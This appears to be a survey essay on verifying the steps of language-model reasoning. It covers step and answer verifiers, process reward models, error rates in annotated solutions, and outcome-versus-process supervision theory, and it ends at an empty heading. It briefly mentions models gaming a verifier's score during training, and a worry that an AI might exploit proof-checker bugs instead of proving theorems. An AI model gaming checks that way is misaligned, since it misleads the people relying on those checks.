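# Checking the steps of a language model's reasoning: what it tells us about the answer, and its use in self-correction and data filtering

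## Steps, answers and the ways to check them

A chain of thought is the text a large language model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. Models do better on hard problems when they write out their working, and people can check the working because it is in plain language. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys ways to check it and distinguishes three parts: the query (the question plus any documents that come with it), the reasoning trace, and the answer. The trace consists of the steps before the answer, and each step is usually a sentence or paragraph that states or derives something.

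That leaves two things to check. An answer verifier judges only the final answer, most often by comparing it with a key. A step verifier judges the individual steps. Either one can be a person, a model or a program. A trace is sound if every step in it is true or follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write a similar condition as

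$$V(S) = V(s_1) \wedge V(s_2) \wedge \dots \wedge V(s_m),$$

where $V(s_i)$ is 1 if step $i$ follows from its premises and 0 if it doesn't. One bad step out of forty makes the whole trace unsound.

The two checks can disagree. Ling and colleagues give a small example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Jerry has a six-sided die. By how many percentage points does his chance of rolling more than 3 exceed his chance of rolling two even numbers in a row? Three of the six faces are greater than 3, so the first chance is 50%. The chance of two even numbers in a row is 25%, so the difference is 25 percentage points.

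GPT-3.5 also answered 25%, but its trace contains two counting errors. It counts two faces greater than 3 instead of three, and so gets 1/3. It then lists three ways of rolling two evens out of 36, when there are nine, and gets 1/12. Both probabilities are too low by exactly 1/6, so the errors cancel in the subtraction, and 1/3 − 1/12 gives the correct 1/4. An answer verifier accepts this solution, while a competent step verifier rejects it at the first sentence.

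### The four combinations

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound trace** | The working holds and leads to the answer. | The working holds, but the answer doesn't match the key. |
| **Flawed trace** | The errors cancel or don't affect the result, or the model guessed well. | An error carries through to the answer. |

The top right cell should be almost empty, because if every step is true or follows from earlier ones, and the answer follows from the steps, the answer is true. Most of the cases in it come from errors made before or after the reasoning. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the structure of arguments, lists good reasoning about a misread question and good reasoning followed by a choice of the wrong option. The reference answer can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics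 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical.

The measured share of solutions with sound steps but a wrong answer also depends on how strict the step check is. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first error in solutions to maths problems, and found an error-free trace with a wrong answer in under 1% of cases. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering calculations, reports good reasoning with a wrong answer in 7–12% of some models' solutions. But it counts reasoning as good from a rubric score of 70 upwards, so a decent derivation with an arithmetic slip qualifies, even though it is flawed under the definition of soundness above.

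Soundness is also a property of the text only. Yeadon and colleagues point out that written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A trace can therefore be sound even if the model reached its answer in a different way.

### Why check the steps at all

Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no effort. In GSM8K, for example, every answer is an integer, so a string match is enough to check it. Checking the steps by reading them is slow and error-prone.

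One reason to check the steps is that many problems have no answer key. A proof, for example, consists of its steps and has no short final answer to match. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test for step verifiers built from recent olympiad problems, and 78.5% of its samples are open-ended in this way. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used problems that mostly have checkable answers, but said they did not expect this to be true in more complex domains.

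The other reason is that some people need the reasoning itself to be right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of a student, who needs correct steps as well as a correct result. Solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning are much harder for a teacher with an answer key to catch than solutions with wrong answers. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, make the same case for law and biomedicine. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that rewarding each step also has a safety benefit, because it trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding only the outcome may reward a bad process.

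### What counts as a step, and as a correct one

Nothing in a model's output reliably marks where a step ends. Researchers split it at sentences, at blank lines, or where another model inserts breaks. *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature, though paragraphs seem to be the most popular choice. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to put each step on its own line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that splitting at blank lines broke some solutions into fragments and left others in long blocks, so they deleted all the line breaks and had a second model insert new ones. *StepWiser* (2025) has written rules for this: a chunk should serve one purpose, and a new chunk begins when the purpose shifts.

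How a solution is divided into steps affects its score. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. At 0.98 per step, five steps give about 0.90 and twenty give about 0.67. Dividing the same text into more steps therefore lowers its score, unless the per-step probabilities rise to match.

"Correct" has several meanings as well. Lee and Hockenmaier separate four:

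- *Groundedness*: the step agrees with the facts in the query.
- *Validity*: the step contains no error of inference or calculation.
- *Coherence*: earlier steps supply what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nobody has mentioned 42.
- *Utility*: the step helps to reach the right answer.

Soundness covers groundedness and validity. It differs from utility, which is whether a step helps reach the correct answer, and researchers confuse the two often enough to cause problems. For example, a true step may not help at all, and Jerry's two false probabilities led to the answer in the answer key.

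Researchers differ on how to label the steps that follow a mistake. If a step concludes that x = 2 when x is 3, the next five steps may do flawless algebra with the wrong value. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues consider it debatable whether such steps are correct and ask only for the earliest error. Lightman and colleagues also stop labelling there. Pandit and colleagues are stricter and mark every step that relies on a mistake as wrong.

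Newer models make this harder because they try approaches, express doubts and backtrack. Yeadon and colleagues count a false claim made along the way as an error, but not proposing an approach and then dropping it. They adopted this rule as a result of a pilot study, in which exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement in the discussion.

### Four kinds of step verifier

**Human annotators** supply the labels that researchers usually use to evaluate other checking methods. They need subject knowledge and a lot of time. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of work for 1,860 steps. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, with "neutral" as a third option for ambiguous steps. The ProcessBench annotators knew mathematics at doctoral level but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference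 solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions over the whole process, largely because annotators could not agree.

People agree much more often on whether there is an error than on where it is. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Two physicians labelling steps of medical reasoning for *MedPRMBench* (2026) agreed on 84.7% of them. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that require several linked inferences, annotators disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of responses. Some of the mistakes that researchers attribute to a verifier will therefore be annotation errors.

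**Prompted models** are the cheap option. You show a general language model the problem and the trace and ask it to find the error. Yeadon and colleagues tried eight of them on 237 traces without giving them the answer key. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed traces and only 4% of the clean ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed traces, but also 92% of the clean ones. Pandit and colleagues found the opposite failure on olympiad proofs, where weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication.

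A prompted model that sees an answer key also acts partly as an answer verifier, whatever its instructions. Yeadon and colleagues gave models traces with wrong answers and told them that those answers were certified as correct. The share of traces the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the same traces with the true key.

A **process reward model** (PRM) is trained to score each step. It typically reads the question and the steps so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1. An outcome reward model (ORM), by contrast, learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was right. A PRM needs a large set of step labels, and it can learn the errors in them. Human labels are expensive, so many teams generate labels by sampling. In the procedure that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical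 Reasoning*, a model finishes the solution eight times from a given step. In one version, the step counts as correct if any of the eight runs reaches the right answer.

This measures a step's utility, so the label is wrong when a model recovers from a false step or makes a mistake after a true one. When the same team tested PRMs on ProcessBench, the one trained on 860,000 solutions with sampled step labels scored 40.1, against 56.5 for one trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples. (The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on error-free solutions, averaged over four sets of problems.) They also found that many existing PRMs gave their lowest score to the final-answer step suspiciously often, a sign that these PRMs had drifted towards judging the answer. PRMs also do worse on harder problems. Pandit and colleagues tested one that scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, and it scored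 37.3 on their own problems.

**Logic solvers and programs** check steps mechanically, but only once the steps are in a form they can process. In VeriCoT, the system of Feng and colleagues, a language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver tests whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from Charlie's being born in 2005 alone. The language model then looks for a missing premise in the documents or in common sense, here that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the solver tests the formula again. A step fails if it contradicts earlier ones, if no premise can support it, or if the model can't translate it.

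The weak point of this approach is the translation, because a solver can check only the formula it receives. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The team's agent, built on GPT-5.2, translated 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed a test of whether they meant the same as the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap was real error. Newer models do far better. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same team's review attributed only 4 of 54 rejections to bad translation, so distrust of the translation is a weaker objection to this approach than it was a year ago.

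Many systems combine more than one kind of check. *EngTrace* (2025) generates engineering problems from templates, so a program already has every intermediate value. The program can check those values and the arithmetic, while a model judges the rest. *VeryTrace* (2026) combines structured checks with a model and reports a false acceptance rate of 9.7% and a false rejection rate of 11.4% on GSM8K solutions. It needs more computation as the number of steps grows, which is a drawback for long traces.

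### What people do with the result

Checking a model's answers or steps has four main uses. The simplest is choosing among answers by sampling N solutions and keeping the one the verifier scores highest, which is called best-of-N. The usual alternative is majority voting, which keeps the most common answer and needs no verifier. A check can also prompt a revision, where the model receives feedback on what failed and tries again. It can filter training data, so that a model learns only from examples whose answer (an answer filter) or steps (a step filter) pass. Finally, it can supply a reward in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers choosing and rewarding at length. Feng and colleagues try revision and filtering, along with a form of training on preferences between accepted and rejected traces.

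These uses require different things from a verifier. Choosing needs only a decent ranking. Revision works best if the verifier identifies the step that is actually wrong. A filter can throw away good examples when there are plenty, but the model learns from the bad ones it lets through. Using the verifier's score as a reward is the most demanding use, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. That includes gaming the verifier, which means raising the score in ways that don't improve the reasoning.

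*Base accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right. *Pass rate* is the share of traces the verifier accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted traces whose final answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If a verifier accepts 40 of the traces, and 34 of those have right answers, then base accuracy is 70%, the pass rate is 40% and precision is 85%.

The 15-point gap between precision and base accuracy is more informative than precision alone. If a model is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts traces at random has a precision of about 95%. A very low pass rate is also a warning sign, because a verifier can score very well by accepting only the easiest cases.

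In the example, the verifier accepted 6 wrong answers (false passes) and rejected 36 right ones (false alarms). Both counts are based only on whether the final answer was right. Some of the 36 rejected traces may have reached the right answer through faulty steps, as in the example of Jerry's dice, and in those cases the verifier was right about the steps.

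## What theory says about sound steps and right answers

Formal mathematics is the only field where checking the steps settles whether the conclusion is right. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In principle a person could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps, so mathematicians use software. In Lean, a proof counts only if a small program called the kernel accepts it.

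On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which no referee could read. The next day came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that certifies the proof as correct on four grounds:

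- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before there was a proof.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools made the comparison.
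- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, some of them by outside programmers and in other programming languages.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel replayed all 175,187 modules without rejecting any, and that the main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. The reliability of a check like this doesn't depend on how often the AI that wrote the proof makes mistakes.

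Even when every step is sound, the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the source of the four conditions, illustrates this with a botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its AI-generated theorems, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

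The checker may also have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models got good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless someone asked it to. He wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

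Even in formal proof checking, rejection is much less informative than acceptance. One bad line stops a proof from compiling whether or not the theorem is true. A sign error invalidated the proofs in three of the OpenAI papers that came without Lean code, but that doesn't make their theorems false.

### What an ordinary trace lacks

A chain of thought in plain English differs from a Lean proof in three ways that matter for the answer.

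An ordinary reasoning trace has no agreed premises, whereas everything in the Riemann proof goes back to Mathlib and three axioms. The trace relies on the question, an interpretation of it, and background facts that the model uses without justification. Two competent readers can disagree about whether the model was entitled to assume those facts.

Nobody completely checks reasoning written in ordinary language. A step like "rearranging gives x = 4" may contain five inferences, and a person or a model usually judges them at a glance. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean, by contrast, checks every inference, including the ones a mathematician would skip.

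Errors can also cancel, so a right answer is only weak evidence that the steps were sound. A language model can continue from a false statement, and a later mistake can undo the earlier one, as with Jerry's dice. Lean prevents this because a false lemma has no proof, so everything that depends on it fails too.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others. These probabilities multiply, like the step scores of Lightman and colleagues, so a trace of n steps is sound with probability rⁿ. If the model gets 98% of its steps right, a 20-step trace is sound about 67% of the time and a 100-step trace about 13% of the time. For 20-step traces to be sound 95% of the time, the model would need to get 99.7% of its steps right.

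Real errors aren't independent, because they cluster on hard problems. If per-step reliability is 100% on half the problems and 96% on the other half, the average is still 98%, but 72% of 20-step traces are sound instead of 67%. Models also catch some of their own errors. The formula is a rough guide to how quickly the share of sound traces falls as traces get longer, and it tends to underestimate that share.

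It also gives the probability of a sound trace, which is lower than the probability of a right answer. Suppose sound traces always end in right answers, and flawed ones do so 30% of the time (an invented figure). The model then answers 67% + 0.3 × 33% ≈ 77% of questions correctly, and about 13% of its right answers come from a flawed trace. A perfect step verifier would accept no wrong answers, but it would reject those 13% of the right ones.

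The verifier's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps will accept only 82% of sound 20-step traces and 37% of sound 100-step traces.

### From pass rates to precision

How much should a pass from an imperfect verifier raise our confidence in the answer? Three numbers determine this: the base accuracy a, the pass rate t among right answers, and the pass rate f among wrong answers. Of all the answers, a share at is right and accepted, and a share (1 − a)f is wrong and accepted, so

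$$\text{precision} = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f}.$$

If a model gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, and a verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the verifier accepts 560 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Of the 650 answers it accepts, 86% are right, which is its precision.

If the same verifier checks 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, it accepts 760 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so its precision is 98%. But it rejects 190 right answers and only 35 wrong ones, so about 84% of the answers it rejects are right.

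| Base accuracy | Pass rate | Precision | Gain over base accuracy | Share of rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 53% | 23 points | 11% |
| 70% | 65% | 86% | 16 points | 40% |
| 95% | 78% | 98% | 3 points | 84% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows. As the model improves, passing the check adds less to the probability that an answer is right, and a larger share of the rejected answers are right. In the bottom row, asking the model to revise every rejected answer would help only if it corrected more answers than it spoiled.

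A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by t/f, which here is about 2.7. If t equals f, a pass carries no information, however strict the verifier looks. If f is zero, as with a Lean proof of the right statement, precision is 100% whatever t and the base accuracy are. Between these cases, precision depends mostly on f. With a base accuracy of 70% and t still at 0.8, the verifier could accept no more than about 2% of wrong answers if precision is to reach 99%.

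The table holds t and f fixed as base accuracy changes. But verifiers, like the models they check, do worse on hard problems, as Pandit and colleagues saw with their olympiad questions, so the 23-point gain in the top row is probably an overestimate.

### A step's correctness and its prospects

A correct step isn't always useful. One way to measure a step's usefulness is the chance of reaching the right answer from there. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between a process reward model (PRM), which should evaluate the current step, and a value model in reinforcement learning, which predicts the final outcome.

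*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) gives a small example of a correct step in a solution that reaches a wrong answer. A model has to compute 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. It first writes 3x = 153,770, which is 100 too low. It then writes 2y = 181,436, which is correct, and adds the two numbers correctly to get a wrong total. Although the second step is correct, a right answer is unlikely after it, because the total will be wrong unless the model goes back and fixes the first step.

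The sampled step labels that many PRMs learn from are estimates of prospects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. If a second model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from that step (eight in their case) and k of the completions reach the right answer, there are two ways to label the step:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0. \end{cases}$$

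The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate, made from random samples, of the chance that a completion from the step reaches the right answer. The hard label is very lenient because one successful completion is enough for a step to count as correct. If completions from a false step succeed 20% of the time, at least one of eight will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the step will be labelled correct. On hard problems, good steps can also be labelled wrong. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time after a good step, all eight completions will fail about 66% of the time.

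A false step can still have a good chance of leading to the right answer. The completer may notice the mistake and redo the calculation, or make a second mistake that cancels it. The step may also not affect the answer. This is more of a problem with stronger completers. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that a very capable completer can succeed from nearly any step, so its success rate barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

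An outcome reward model can also estimate the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a proof that a model trained ideally on outcome labels does this. The method compares the estimates before and after each step and marks the step as an error if the drop is large enough.

Setlur and colleagues also prefer to score a step by its progress, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it, rather than by the chance after it alone. The technical term for this difference is the step's *advantage*. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. A search that ranks steps by the chance of success after them keeps the harmful step, because it started from a better position.

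They go further and argue that process rewards shouldn't mainly measure correctness, since a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. That is reasonable if the aim is more right answers, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the steps themselves to be right.

### Learning from answers or from steps

Answer labels are far cheaper than step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model loses little by learning from answers alone.

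In their setting a solution has H steps. At each step the model is in some state, takes an action and earns a reward, and the solution's score is the sum of the rewards. With step labels the learner sees every reward. With outcome labels it sees only the sum. Either way, it learns from a fixed set of n solutions that some earlier model produced. The method for outcome labels is simple: find the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded scores, then treat them as if they were real step labels. For any new model, the resulting error in its predicted average score is at most of the order

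$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage. Doubling the number of steps means collecting eight times as many solutions to keep the same bound. That is a polynomial cost. Many researchers had expected an exponential one.

The coverage term C compares how often the new and old models reach each combination of state and action. It is the largest ratio of the new model's frequency to the old model's. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the old model chose between them at random with equal probability, and the new one always picks the better option. If the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, the new model takes each good option twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But the old model produced the full sequence of 20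 good choices only about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰), so the same ratio for whole sequences is about a million. Earlier analyses relied on coverage of whole sequences, which made learning from outcomes look hopeless.

The obvious threat to this result is that errors could cancel, because the fitted rewards could be too high early in a solution and too low later while their sums still matched. The proof addresses this using the fact that many different beginnings lead to the same state, and what happens next depends only on that state. The later error therefore can't offset a different earlier error for each beginning. The sums can fit well only if the error up to a frequently visited state is nearly the same for every beginning, and an error that is always the same doesn't change which solution scores higher.

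Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy (any model that could finish the solution) can serve as a process reward. In the simplest case, a step's advantage is the change in the chance of success, and these changes add up to the final result minus the starting value. If the chance goes from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.9 to 1, the changes are −0.1, +0.5 and +0.1, which add up to 1 − 0.5. The starting value is the same for every solution, so maximizing the sum of the changes also maximizes the final result. Maximizing the sum of the chances themselves has no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case in which it leads to a clearly worse policy. A model could, for example, collect reward for restating the question while its chance of success is high.

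The claim about "any policy" concerns where training ends up, and some policies do not speed up training. Setlur and colleagues show that if a model uses its own advantages as rewards, its updates are the same as with outcome rewards alone. They recommend using the advantages of a different model that is neither too weak nor too strong.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The biggest gap is that the result depends on different solutions passing through the same state, as different games of chess can reach the same position. When a language model writes text, the state is usually everything written so far, as Setlur and colleagues define it, so two traces never share a state once they differ. Coverage of states then amounts to coverage of whole sequences, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge when discussing a related training method. In the coin example, C goes from 2 back to about a million.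 The theorem is good evidence that outcome labels are not hopeless in general, but much weaker evidence about chains of thought.

The score also has to be a sum over steps. In that case, Ren and Xie (2026) found in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of solutions needed grows as H⁴ with outcome labels and H³ with step labels. But if a solution scores 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, which is also how a sound trace is defined, a learner with only outcome labels may need a number of solutions that grows as 2ᴴ, even with good coverage of every individual step. For 20 steps, their bound is about 260,000 solutions. So many are needed because almost every solution in the data fails, and a score of 0 doesn't identify the step that failed. A model that already succeeds on two-thirds of its attempts is in a much better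 position than this worst case.

The result also assumes fixed data, whereas most reinforcement learning on language models generates new solutions during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to that setting, again under a coverage condition, with a guarantee that is weaker by roughly one factor of H. The paper also shows that the equivalence isn't universal by constructing two-step problems that are easy with step rewards and exponentially hard without them.

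Finally, the theorem is about earning a high score, and the score may have nothing to do with soundness. If it only records whether the final answer matches the key, Jerry's two counting errors don't lower it, and learning perfectly from such scores won't teach a model to avoid them. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states that a learner with only outcome labels can tell a valid step from an invalid one only if the two lead to different outcomes. More data won't help it detect a bad step that leaves the answer correct.

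*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns models that write out their thoughts before judging whether a solution is right and are rewarded only for the final verdict. If the verdicts are accurate and the outcome depends closely on which steps are correct, those thoughts must contain information about the steps. The effect is weaker when a model can guess the verdict from superficial features of the solution, because it then doesn't need to follow the solution's reasoning.

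## Annotated solutions: how often right answers rest on wrong steps

The last section used an invented figure of 30% for the share of flawed traces that still end in right answers. Measuring the real share requires labelling the steps in ordinary model output and comparing the labels with the answers. Zheng and colleagues did this for mathematics in December 2024 with ProcessBench, which is still the natural starting point because human experts did the labelling.

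The problems come from GSM8K and three harder public test sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to competition and olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The team then chose 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for each of the other sets, for a total of 3,400. Three experts looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, and the team kept the solution only if three people reached the same verdict.

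| Problem set | Right answers with a wrong step | Flawed solutions with a right answer | First three experts agreed: error-free solutions | First three experts agreed: flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 3.4% | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 15.8% | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 34.1% | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Nearly all right answers to grade-school problems come with correct steps, but about half of those on Omni-MATH include a wrong step. The share of right answers with a wrong step rises with difficulty for all the models, and none is much worse than the rest.

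The share of right answers that contain a wrong step is different from the share of flawed solutions that reach a right answer. The second share depends heavily on the proportion of wrong answers in the sample, which the team fixed at half. Suppose a model gets 90% of MATH problems right, and 18.8% of those right answers contain a wrong step. Then 63% of its flawed solutions end in right answers, compared with 16% in the balanced sample. Balanced sampling distorts the share of right answers with a wrong step much less, although that share still depends on which models wrote the solutions.

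### Why a wrong answer implies a wrong step, but not the reverse

ProcessBench contains no wrong answers with error-free steps, because the team dropped the few that the experts found, mostly on olympiad-level problems. Such cases are rare because correct steps lead to a correct answer. A solution also usually states its answer in the last step, so an expert who knows the answer is wrong can find at least one false statement there.

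But a flawed trace can still reach the right answer. Two errors can cancel, as with Jerry's dice, or the false step may be a side remark that the model never uses again. A slip in the fourth digit can disappear when the model rounds. On a multiple-choice question, a bad argument may be enough to identify the right option. The model may also have memorized the answer, or jump to it without support, which some researchers call a "miracle step".

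*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) looked at flawed solutions to grade-school problems. These solutions were more than twice as likely to reach the right answer when every step was relevant to the problem and coherent with the steps before it. This fits the intuition that a slip within a good plan does less harm than a bad plan.

Because of this asymmetry, even a perfect step verifier would reject 51.8% of the right answers on Omni-MATH.

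### How solid the ProcessBench rates are

The rates leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded. Assuming the discards were spread evenly, the 51.8% on Omni-MATH would fall to 36% if every discarded right-answer solution was sound and rise to 66% if every one was flawed. The upper half of that range is more likely, because the experts agreed quickly on error-free solutions and much less often on flawed ones. Even when all five experts saw an error, the team discarded the solution if too few of them named the same step.

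The ProcessBench experts could also see the reference answers, which may have made them lenient towards solutions that ended correctly. Some evidence for this comes from models. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight model judges the true answer, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed traces with wrong answers, but no more, and perhaps slightly fewer, of those with right answers. If people react the same way, the experts missed some of the errors behind right answers.

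Other features of the dataset push the rate up. The experts could mark a step as wrong because it lacked a necessary justification, so some of the "wrong steps" on olympiad problems are gaps in the argument rather than false statements. It is also unclear what counts as a right final answer for part of Omni-MATH. Pandit and colleagues classify 10.3% of ProcessBench as open-ended, and all of those problems come from Omni-MATH, where they would make up about a third of the set. A language model decided which final answers matched the references, but a match means little when the answer is a proof, so some of the 259 flawed "right answers" may be failed proofs.

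The increase with difficulty is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage. It appears in four problem sets and twelve models, and the possible biases would have to be very uneven to produce it.

Comparing solutions is also safer than comparing steps. In the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, 42% of the steps are wrong, but their rule counts as wrong every step that relies on an earlier mistake. If those steps weren't counted as wrong, the figure would be lower, but the share of solutions with at least one error would be the same. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

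### Stronger models and other subjects

Yeadon and colleagues have the best data on recent frontier models. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve 79 very hard physics questions in numbered steps. Nobody balanced the sample, so the mix of right and wrong answers is whatever the models produced:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No false step** | 130 | 0 |
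| **At least one false step** | 24 | 83 |

About 16% of the right answers contain a false step, and about 22% of the flawed traces end in a right answer. The hypothetical figure of 30% was fairly close.

The 16% is much lower than the 51.8% on Omni-MATH, even though the physics questions are also at the edge of what the models can do. This may be because the models are far better than the ones from 2024, or because the labelling rule is more lenient and doesn't count a plausible but unsupported claim or an omitted proof as an error. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. The 24 flawed traces with right answers also have the least certain labels in the dataset. The lead author had to settle 16 of them personally, compared with 26 of the other 213.

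Outside mathematics and physics, steps are harder to judge as true or false. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested reasoning from a supplied text, using logic questions from standardized exams and questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. They call a step unfaithful if it contradicts the text or makes a claim that the text doesn't support. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 traces from ten models. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

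An unfaithful step can still be true, though, as when a model uses a fact from its training rather than from the passages. The category that includes such steps, along with fabrications and inferences beyond the evidence, makes up 46.2% of the errors on the Wikipedia questions. It is therefore unsurprising that many traces with unfaithful steps reach the right answer.

The 437 traces are also unusual, because the team made the test hard by choosing traces on which three model judges disagreed. This excluded obviously bad traces, which presumably end in wrong answers more often, so 49.5% is probably too high for ordinary output. The labels look reliable, since the annotators' agreement on faithfulness had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

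In engineering, the flaws behind right answers are mostly small. For *EngTrace*, fifteen experts labelled every step in 300 responses from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They marked 178 wrong steps in responses with right answers, and 175 of those were calculation slips. The experts also judged whether each response's reasoning was sound overall, and this closely matched whether its answer was right (an AUROC of 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). So when a response had a right answer, the experts usually judged its reasoning sound even if they had marked a slip in one of its steps. Those traces are flawed by the strict definition of soundness, but their answers don't seem to rest on the flaws.

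*EngTrace* also reports automatic checks on eleven other models. One program recomputes the arithmetic shown in each response. It flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% of the right answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and in 14.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 5, although the two models get nearly the same share of final answers right. The highest rate was 23.2%, for an older Qwen model that writes out about three times as much arithmetic as most of the others and so has more chances to make a mistake. A domain expert reviewed 189 of the flags and found that 171 were real errors.

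Those rates understate how common flawed steps are, because the checks miss most of them. On the 300 expert-labelled responses, the arithmetic program and a model judge together found only 36% of the wrong steps behind right answers. A later run of the arithmetic program alone found 43%.

False statements that don't change the numbers are the hardest to catch. The team planted 60 of these in clean responses. In one, the text defines the hydraulic radius of a channel as perimeter divided by area, but the calculation below it correctly divides area by perimeter. The programs caught none of the 60, and four model judges caught at most about a third.

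### When models do the labelling

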